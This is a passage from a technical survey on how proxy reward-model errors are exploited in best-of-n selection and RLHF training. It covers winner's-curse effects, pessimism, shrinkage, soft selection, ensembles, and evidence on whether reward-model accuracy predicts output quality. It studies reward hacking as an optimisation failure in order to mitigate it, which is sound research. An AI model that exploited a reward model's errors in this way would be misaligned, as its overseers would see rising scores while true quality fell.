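| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

The output with the highest score can still be a good choice when that score is inflated. If true rewards also vary across outputs with a standard deviation of 1, the output chosen by best-of-100 has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected true reward of 1.77. The expected true reward under best-of-10 is only 1.09, so the extra draws still help.

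True reward falls with n when the reward model's worst mistakes are among its highest scores. Suppose an output's true reward equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that outputs in the top 1% are worthless. The highest of n percentiles has density n u^(n−1), so the expected true reward of best-of-n is

∫ u · n u^(n−1) du from 0 to 0.99 = n/(n+1) · 0.99^(n+1).

This is 0.49 for one draw, 0.81 for ten, 0.36 for 100 and almost 0 for 1,000. The average score percentile of the returned output rises throughout, so someone watching only the scores would see steady improvement.

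### Discounting as better estimation

Discounting looks like risk aversion, but it can follow from the expected-value criterion. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution across outputs, and a score s has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The expected reward given the score is then

E[r | s] = s / (1 + σ²).

A score of 2 with σ = 2 implies an expected reward of 2/5, or 0.4. A score of 1.5 with σ = 0.2 implies 1.5/1.04, or 1.44. The second output has the higher expected reward despite its lower score, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should choose it. If the assumed distributions are right and the errors are independent, discounting also removes the winner's curse, because the expected true reward of the chosen output equals its discounted score, however many candidates there were.

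This kind of discounting, known as shrinkage, changes the choice only when the estimation uncertainty σ differs between outputs. If σ is the same for all of them, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Rater disagreement, which σ does not measure here, is a separate reason for caution.

Shrinkage also differs from pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one output scores −2 with σ = 2 and another scores −1 with σ = 0.2. Shrinkage changes the scores to −0.4 and −0.96, so the first output ranks higher, because its true reward is probably closer to average than its score. Subtracting σ gives −4 and −1.2, so the second ranks higher. Both methods lower uncertain scores at the top of the ranking, where best-of-n usually chooses. But when a score already equals the expected reward, the expected-value criterion does not require subtracting a penalty.

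### Why overestimates do more harm

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, split the regret of any choice based on a proxy into two parts. For the best output y* and the output ŷ with the highest score,

r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ min over y of { [r(y*) − r(y)] + [r(y) − s(y)] } + max over y of [s(y) − r(y)].

This holds because the regret equals [r(y*) − s(ŷ)] + [s(ŷ) − r(ŷ)]. Since ŷ has the highest score, the first bracket is the smallest possible value of r(y*) − s(y), which is the minimum in the formula. The second bracket is the overestimate for one output, so it can't exceed the largest overestimate.

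Choosing the highest-scoring output works well if at least one good output has a score that isn't much too low and no bad output has a score that is much too high. With many candidates, the second condition is much more likely to fail. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are good. Each good output independently has a 5% chance of being scored much too low, and each bad output has the same chance of being scored much too high. The chance that all ten good outputs are seriously underrated is about one in ten trillion, while the chance that at least one of the 90 bad outputs is seriously overrated is about 99%.

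Pessimism removes the second part of the bound. Suppose the error of each score is at most u(y), and the system returns the output with the highest s(y) − u(y). This lower bound never exceeds the true reward, so for every candidate y,

r(ŷ) ≥ s(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ s(y) − u(y) ≥ r(y) − 2u(y).

If the best candidate has a reward of 4 and another has a reward of 3.9 with u = 0.1, the regret is at most 0.3. This holds however large the reward model's errors on the other candidates are, as long as the values of u bound those errors.

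Buckman and colleagues apply this argument to policies learned from a fixed dataset. Their penalty has an adjustable strength from 0 to 1, and they find that an intermediate value is generally best. Full pessimism avoids overestimates but rejects good options that the data barely cover. They distinguish penalties based on estimated uncertainty from "proximal" penalties, which discourage any departure from the policy that produced the data. A proximal penalty needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it discourages even departures that the data support well, and it may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

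### Selecting less sharply

Soft best-of-n also works without an uncertainty estimate. It draws n outputs and picks one by the softmax rule from the discussion of policy value, with probability proportional to exp(λsᵢ). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive this rule by choosing the probabilities pᵢ that maximise

Σ pᵢsᵢ + H(p)/λ,

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, which is largest when all candidates are equally likely. At λ = 0 the rule amounts to a single ordinary draw from the language model, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

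Softening also limits how far the policy moves from the language model. For scores between 0 and 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is at most log[ n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ)) ]. With n = 1,000 draws and λ = 2, this bound is 2.0, compared with log 1,000, or 6.9, for best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues report that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

But the rule doesn't account for which scores are unreliable. In the shrinkage example, soft selection at λ = 1 returns the output with the uncertain score of 2 in 62% of cases. Its expected reward is 0.79, which is better than the 0.4 from taking the highest score. But choosing between the two outputs at random would give 0.92, and discounting each score correctly would give 1.44.

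HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, uses measured true rewards to decide how hard to select. It has four steps:

1. Collect outputs that have both a proxy score and a true reward, perhaps from a stronger but slower reward model.
2. Replace each score with its percentile u among the language model's outputs.
3. Estimate how the true reward r(u) varies with the percentile.
4. Find the n or λ at which selecting harder stops raising the expected true reward.

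For best-of-n, the last step means solving

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

For soft best-of-n, the condition is that score percentile and true reward have zero covariance among the returned outputs. Raising λ shifts probability towards higher-scoring outputs, which helps only while those outputs also tend to have higher true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under common conditions, including those of best-of-n, expected true reward either moves in one direction as λ rises or has a single turning point, so a suitable λ is easy to search for.

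In the example with the worthless top 1%, the equation gives n = 9.5, and best-of-9 and best-of-10 tie at 0.81. Soft selection from a very large pool also reaches 0.81, at λ ≈ 10.6. Tuning n or λ avoids the collapse, but neither method can distinguish the worthless outputs from good ones that also score highly. A system that could do so would get close to 0.99.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true reward fall as the score rose among the top 5%. From around n = 50, well-tuned soft selection gave an expected reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. They then trained small proxy reward models on preferences from a larger "gold" model, in some cases with 25% of the labels corrupted, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where best-of-n got worse with more draws, tuning soft selection's parameter λ kept the true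 reward at its peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with the gold model, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores. The main practical limit is that tuning λ requires true rewards. A single λ for all prompts can also be too cautious for some and too aggressive for others.

A robotics experiment found smaller benefits. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy proposed 75 short action sequences at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule, over 60 task cases, each repeated ten times.

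| Error in the simulator | Highest score | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in predicted object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The two larger gains are about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent, and the table shows the best of four soft settings. Taking the highest score from an accurate simulator gave 49.8%, less than soft selection achieved with two of the flawed simulators. Chance or some other benefit of randomness may therefore account for part of the gain. Khattar and colleagues call the mitigation modest.

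They also kept only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, but this filter can't remove an unsafe action when that prediction is wrong. At the same decision points, the number of unsafe actions selected rose from 95 to 161 when the number of candidates increased from five to 75.

### Capping how much more likely an output can become

The bound from the mean squared error (MSE) allows the regret of best-of-n to grow as √(n · MSE). Huang and colleagues prove that, for some language models and reward models, the regret is at least this large up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, the regret may shrink only in proportion to MSE^(1/3), whereas the best possible rate is MSE^(1/2).

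The best achievable regret also depends on coverage, which measures how readily the language model produces the outputs of a good comparison policy π₀:

C = E[ π₀(y) / π_base(y) ], with y drawn from π₀.

If π₀ always returns one output that the language model produces 1% of the time, C is 100. Huang and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼√(C · MSE), which is 0.025 here if the MSE is 0.0001.

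Their method, inference-time pessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. It aims for the policy that maximises the mean score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the language model, a measure that penalises large increases in an output's probability especially heavily. That policy is

π(y) = π_base(y) · max(0, (s(y) − t)/β),

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system first draws n outputs and finds the t at which the average multiplier is 1. It then draws new outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. It returns the first one accepted, or one final draw if it rejects all n.

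Suppose scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are equally common and β = 0.12. The threshold is then 0.6. Outputs scoring 1.0 get a multiplier of 3.33, those scoring 0.8 get 1.67, and the rest get 0. If no output can score above 1.0, the system always accepts outputs scoring 1.0 and accepts those scoring 0.8 half the time. Two thirds of the returned outputs score 1.0 and a third score 0.8.

The cap on the multiplier protects against flawed outputs that the reward model overrates. A flawed output that the language model produces once in 10,000 draws has at most a 0.033% chance of being chosen, even if the reward model gives it the top score and the developer draws a million outputs. Under best-of-n, the multiplier can approach n.

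Up to a constant, the regret is at most √(C · MSE) + βC + MSE/β once n is large enough. This bound is smallest when β is √(MSE/C), which is 0.001 in the coverage example. A larger β keeps the system too close to the language model, and a smaller one lets it exploit more scoring errors. With β at 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the system needs about 1,000 draws, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. More draws can still make the results worse, but they can't push the regret above the bound. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while inference-time pessimism showed no such fall.

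This is a proximal form of pessimism, since it penalises the policy for moving away from the language model. Yu, Wu and Block argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) that it is too conservative in practice, because it penalises unusual outputs even when the reward model is unlikely to have misjudged them.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues' own method, which they call caution, applies the penalty to individual outputs. It reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for exploring situations it can't yet predict. A small network learns to predict the activations at one layer of the reward model, using typical responses from the language model as training data. The network should predict well on outputs like those it has seen and badly on strange ones. Best-of-n then ranks outputs by

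s(x, y) − c · (prediction error on y),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs prompts but no human labels, and scoring an output costs roughly twice as much as before.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model on three sets of reasoning problems. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws, both in per cent.

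| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward score removed most of the decline and raised the peak. But the penalty alone did almost as well, and it did better than the combination on the other two sets. The reward model's scores were evidently unreliable on those problems, and choosing the most typical response worked better than using the scores at all. Typical responses to a maths problem may often be correct because many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. The same penalty could do harm in creative writing, where a good output may be unusual.

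When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model's own activations, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for Yu and colleagues' best setting. The prediction error still measures unfamiliarity rather than the likely gap between a score and the true reward, so developers have to tune c and can't treat the result as a calibrated lower bound.

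Human ratings also provide some evidence, since the Caution baseline had a higher mean rating than best-of-n in the tests by Zou and colleagues.

### Ensembles and uncertain reward heads

Training several reward models gives a more direct estimate of uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely different scores to a simple factual answer about who created Superman.

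A developer can rank outputs by the ensemble's mean score, by its lowest score, or by its mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of

V = −β log E[ exp(−R/β) ],

where R is the reward according to a randomly chosen model. This is the entropic value from DARC with reward models in place of raters and 1/β in place of β. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near 0 gives the lowest score. If R is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

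V = μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten models score an output at 4 and two score it at 0. The mean is 3.2 and the sample variance is 2.84. At β = 1, the exact value is 1.54 and the normal formula gives 1.78. At β = 0.25, the exact value is 0.40, but the normal formula gives −2.5, which is lower than any model's score. The approximation is therefore risky when a few models score an output far below the rest. However, small ensembles have too few scores to estimate much beyond the mean and variance. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is already about 71%.

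A Gaussian posterior over the reward head is an alternative that takes less compute. The head is the last layer, which turns the language model's features φ into a score. The developer keeps a normal distribution over the head's weights, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, instead of a single set. The score then has mean m·φ and variance φᵀΣφ, so one pass through the model gives both numbers. The variance is high for outputs whose features point in directions that the training data rarely covered. It can't reflect errors in the features, because the method treats the features as fixed.

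Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so there is no extra parameter to tune. They acknowledge that the two numbers have different purposes and needn't be equal. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule.

It also complicates the case for pessimism with a different derivation, which treats reward as evidence that an output is optimal and gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the score. The penalty comes from assuming an adversary who picks an unfavourable reward distribution, not from probability theory alone. If the posterior is accurate, the expected-value criterion uses μ without adjustment. A developer who cares only about the mean therefore needs some reason to think μ is too high for uncertain outputs before penalising them, for instance because the posterior is overconfident about outputs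 unlike the training data.

### Errors that all the models share

Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. With J models, the variance of the mean score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement between models is (J − 1)/J · Var(u), which doesn't include the shared part. The table gives two examples with five models.

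| Shared error variance | Individual error variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The ensemble whose members disagree ten times as much is more accurate. A penalty on disagreement would barely affect the other ensemble, where selection can exploit the shared error most.

More careful analysis of the scores can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Only an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or a proof checker, can distinguish the two cases. Noise in that measure also looks like an error shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, so that the noise cancels.

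If the error of the mean score has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate for the output selected from n candidates is at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With v = 1, this bound is 2.15 for 10 candidates and 3.72 for 1,000, not far above the exact figures of 1.54 and 3.24. The bound is proportional to the standard deviation √v, so averaging an ensemble lowers it only slightly when the members' errors are highly correlated. At the correlation of 0.78 that Liu and colleagues found among model judges, averaging six of them would lower the bound by only about 10%.

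### Caution during training

Reinforcement learning can use uncertainty to decide how far to move a policy from the starting model. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the usual penalty for moving away by the variance of each score, so the policy changes less where the reward model is unsure. In a simulation with three possible outputs, the worst output had the noisiest score. An ordinary policy, trained without regard to variance, did worse than choosing at random in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware policy. Part of this safety comes from moving less. The theorem behind the method scales the constraint so that the variance-aware policy cannot move further than the ordinary one. The theorem also concerns the chance of doing worse than the starting policy, not the mean reward. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary policy may do better when the scores are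 accurate.

They also trained 80 language models with each method for several combinations of language model and reward model. The true rewards of the variance-aware models varied less. This makes a single training run more predictable, but it doesn't show that the average model improved.

Caution at one stage of training might not carry over to the next. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data with three strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then trained each version further on scores from an ensemble of three reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the ensemble's score gained more than the true reward, each measured from its starting value. It was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and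 145.8 with the strongest.

The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three settings would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap between proxy and true reward was negative for most of training, and the damage measure ignores negative gaps. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty leaves the model with less varied outputs, which makes later exploitation easier. But the three models had nearly identical entropy (0.81 to 0.82) before the second stage. The second-stage penalty also increased with the first-stage penalty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

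## Whether more accurate reward models lead to better outputs

Discounting uncertain scores limits the damage from a reward model's errors. A developer could also try to reduce the errors themselves by collecting more data or training a larger reward model. Supporters of prediction-focused losses expect this to improve outputs because small enough errors guarantee small regret, while supporters of decision-focused losses expect it to help only if it removes errors that change which output the reward model chooses.

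Most tests of this question measure accuracy, the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still have a large squared error, for example if it halves every true score. A weak link between accuracy and output quality is therefore not necessarily evidence against fitting scores by squared error.

### Accuracy and the top of the ranking

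If a reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, best-of-n always returns the best of the n candidates. Razin and colleagues prove this and contrast it with reinforcement learning, where a perfect ranking guarantees much less.

Even for best-of-n, the guarantee fails when the ranking is only nearly perfect. The reward model from the last section ranked outputs correctly, except that the 1% with the highest scores were worthless. Almost all its mistakes are on pairs with one output from that 1%, so its accuracy is 98%. Another reward model ranks the top half of outputs perfectly but orders the bottom half at random. A quarter of all pairs lie entirely in the bottom half, and it gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%.

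| Reward model | Accuracy | Mean true reward, best-of-10 | Mean true reward, best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the top 1% | 98% | 0.81 | almost 0 |
| Random in the bottom half | 87.5% | 0.91 | 0.999 |

Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, wherever the pair lies in the ranking. This supports the decision-focused argument that it matters where errors fall. It also supports measuring accuracy differently, for instance by how often a reward model picks the best of several candidates.

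### Score gaps and reward variance in training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. Suppose a language model produces the three burn answers equally often. Training then finds the best policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a penalty weight β of 1. Each answer's probability becomes proportional to exp(s/β). The mean true reward before training is 2.73.

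| Scores for A, B and C | Mean squared error | True reward of the top-scoring answer | Mean true reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.6, 1.0 (half the true rewards) | 1.94 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 3.1, 3.0, 2.0 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 2.93 |
| 3.0, 3.2, 2.0 (the true rewards) | 0 | 3.2 | 2.95 |

The half-scale model is better for best-of-n but worse for training, because its small reward gaps barely change the policy. A developer could fix this by halving β. Training would then produce the same policy as the true rewards do with the original β.

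Small gaps also slow training down. The simplest kind of policy is a softmax with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each output. Without the penalty, the gradient given earlier for the softmax policy value changes the logit of output y at the rate

π(y) · [ s(y) − the policy's mean score ].

If the likely outputs all have nearly the same score, every bracketed term is small and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the mean true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting policy. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

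Rescaling the scores helps only if they are too close together everywhere. A reward model could spread its scores widely over outputs that the policy almost never produces, but score all the likely ones between 0.50 and 0.51. Razin and colleagues use this idea to show that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly. A reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly can train it much faster by giving one good output a far higher score than everything else. They also construct two reward models, each of which trains the policy faster than the other from some starting policies. The last two results assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every output, which no real language model has.

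In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B and used a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. A sixth kept the true ranking but had artificially small gaps between scores. All scores had the same overall scale. The table includes three of the five trained reward models.

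| Source of scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

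The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations are based on six reward models, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that including the artificial one contributes to the negative correlation with accuracy. Accuracy mattered more later in training. When training on a learned score ran long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell.

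In another experiment with public reward models, the best reward model for training differed from one language model to another. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

Neither side of the dispute predicts all of this. Regret as a training loss doesn't penalise small gaps, because it is zero for any reward model that ranks the best output first. Squared error penalises artificially small gaps. But the true reward has a squared error of zero, and the policy still learned more slowly from it than from one of the learned scores in the first couple of passes.

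### When a small error allows a large regret

A small average error can hide a large error on a rare output. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare the best policy for the true reward with the best policy for a learned score, both under the usual penalty. For bounded rewards, they prove that

difference in mean true reward ≤ C(β) · SD(r) · √MSE.

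SD(r) is the standard deviation of the true reward, and both SD(r) and the MSE are computed over the starting model's outputs. The bound supports the prediction-focused side, because a lower squared error limits how much harm the reward model's errors can do. But the constant C(β) can be very large when the penalty is weak.

Suppose the starting model produces a flawed output, worth 0, once in 10,000 draws, and all its other outputs are worth 0.5. The reward model scores every output correctly except the flawed one, which it scores as 1. The MSE is 0.0001 in every row of the table.

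| Penalty weight β | Flawed outputs after training | Mean true reward | C(β) must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.50 | 2.35 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.49 | 146 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.16 | 6,880 |

More generally, if flawed outputs make up a small share p of the starting model's outputs and outscore the rest by g, they become the majority once β falls below about g / ln(1/p) (0.054 here). A reward model with low test error can therefore still lead to high regret if its errors are on outputs that were rare in the test data but become common through training.

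Monteiro Paes and colleagues blame part of the problem on the Bradley-Terry loss. They argue that even perfectly minimising this loss leaves the error in the scores unbounded, although some of that error is a harmless constant for each prompt that the loss leaves undetermined. They propose collecting information about how strong preferences are, which would improve prediction without requiring a decision-focused loss.

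Their analysis also leads to a more direct test of a reward model. After ideal training on s, the mean true reward is

E[ r · exp(s/β) ] / E[ exp(s/β) ], with outputs drawn from the starting model.

A developer with a gold model can estimate this before any training by scoring a sample of outputs with both models. In the researchers' tests, these estimates typically settled within 1,000 outputs per prompt, but needed more when β was small. A sample of 1,000 would contain the example's flawed output only about 10% of the time, so the test would usually miss the danger.

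Real training also falls short of the ideal policy. On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared how much reward different methods gained for a given distance from the starting model. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, but the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed far below it. How well the algorithm optimises can therefore matter as much as which reward model it uses.

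### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning that the logit formula describes.

| Error | Typical effect on training |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's mean score | Harmless, unless the output is the best one |
| A wrong score for an output the policy almost never produces | Nearly harmless |
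| A low score for a mediocre output that is more likely than the best one | Can help |
| A middling score for a bad output that is more likely than the best one | Can slow training |
| A score above the best output's for a bad output | Can make the policy adopt the bad output |

The claim about improbable outputs is consistent with the example in which a one-in-10,000 output took over the policy, because the two concern different lengths of training. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed training time, and the longer that time is, the rarer the output has to be for the guarantee to apply. The example describes the policy that training eventually reaches.

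Surprisingly, an error in the reward model can help training. Suppose a policy produces its best output, worth 1, with probability 1%, a mediocre output, worth 0.8, with probability 30%, and each of 69 bad outputs, worth −1, with probability 1%. The mean reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014. The mediocre output gains probability so quickly that the best output's probability falls at first. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre output at −1, the best output's probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the mistaken score if the best output starts out improbable enough.

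In the example, though, the mean true reward initially falls slightly with the mistaken score, while with correct scores it rises quickly towards 0.8. The error helps only if training continues long enough to find something better than the mediocre output. It never helps in best-of-n. With four draws and random tie-breaking, the same mistake lowers the mean true reward from 0.40 to −0.40, because the best output is among the candidates only 4% of the time.

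The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. Giving half the reward for each constraint could cause the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct answers could then teach it both. Both kinds of reward usually worked when the two constraints were about equally easy at the start. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded despite a large difference in difficulty, and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

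Shang and colleagues used the classification to build a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a ranking mistake if every rejected output scores below the policy's mean score. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the gain in true reward, again as scored by a gold model. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs didn't consistently help.

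### Evidence from best-of-n

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of how accuracy relates to regret. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of preference data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They measured the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a share of the gain from optimising the gold model directly. For best-of-n, the rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

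Wen and colleagues also varied the test data. For maths prompts, best-of-n results had a correlation of 0.61 with reward-model accuracy on maths, but never more than 0.35 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Drawing the test answers from the same language model that best-of-n used didn't consistently improve the prediction. Increasing the number of answers per prompt did, even with the same labelling budget. The finding about the source of the answers may not apply generally. Random label errors probably make a reward model less accurate on all outputs, whereas the reward models in the Pythia experiment were trained on different kinds of output, so their accuracy depended heavily on which outputs the researchers tested.

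*RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar pattern in tests of code and maths, where reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains over a single standard answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test. Their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one language model, on seven other test sets covering maths, code, facts, instructions and general requests. The correlation between the average benchmark score and the average best-of-16 result was 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions were the best single predictor.

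This is strong evidence that accuracy matters for best-of-n, but it comes from reward models that vary widely in quality, and a developer usually chooses among a few good ones. A benchmark that reliably rules out poor reward models can still be mediocre at ranking the best. If the relationship is linear with equal scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.87 falls to about 0.51 among reward models whose scores have a third of the original spread.

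Most of the seven test sets have checkable answers, so a better output is a correct one. The correlation could be lower for advice or creative writing, where people may disagree about how to rank the outputs.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The link between reward model accuracy and output quality is weaker in training. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which they ran without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On maths prompts, the correlation between accuracy on maths and the PPO result was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

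Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of the T5 language model to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They took the reward models from different stages of training so that their accuracy varied, from 49% to 69% in the case of relevance.

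That finding depends on the separate reward models that Chen and colleagues used to evaluate the language models. Their accuracy was 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness, barely higher than that of the best reward models used in training. No people rated the outputs, so a policy that scored slightly worse might not have been worse. The more accurate reward models had also been trained for longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of overfitting. The result is preliminary evidence of a possible problem.

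*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) likewise found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the results of training with them. The scores of top models fall in a narrow range, so small differences in other properties can easily outweigh differences in accuracy.

Malik and colleagues repeated their comparison with PPO, using 17 reward models and an 8-billion-parameter language model from the Tulu 3 family. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine test sets, and a version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but extra accuracy beyond a moderate level made little difference. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to about the same level as direct training.

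Results fell sharply when the reward model didn't match the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from a different version of the underlying language model than the policy did, and training with them often failed to improve the policy. A reward model fitted to preferences on a different set of prompts also did worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model.

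Lambert and Calandra call this kind of problem objective mismatch. Training with human feedback has several stages, each with its own objective. The reward model is trained to minimise a preference loss on existing outputs, the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score on its own outputs, and the developer judges the policy by other tests or by users' responses. Success at one stage doesn't ensure success at the next, and improving the reward model helps only while it is the stage that most limits the final result.

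*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) shows the mismatch with model judges. The researchers trained judges of five sizes to pick the better of two short stories. "Answer-only" judges learned from examples to give a verdict immediately. "Thinking" judges learned through reinforcement learning to reason first. Each policy repeatedly wrote pairs of new stories and trained on a judge's choice of the better one in each pair. A larger judge, fitted to votes on Reddit, served as the gold model for all comparisons.

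When comparing existing stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Yet the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead at the peak of training was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. The intervals for five of the eight differences excluded zero, but they don't account for variation between training runs.

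The researchers also saved one thinking judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%, but this was one series of runs, so the difference could partly be chance. Much larger gains in accuracy did help. Policies trained by fitted judges peaked higher than those trained by the same judges before fitting, although with thinking judges this lead had disappeared by the end of training.

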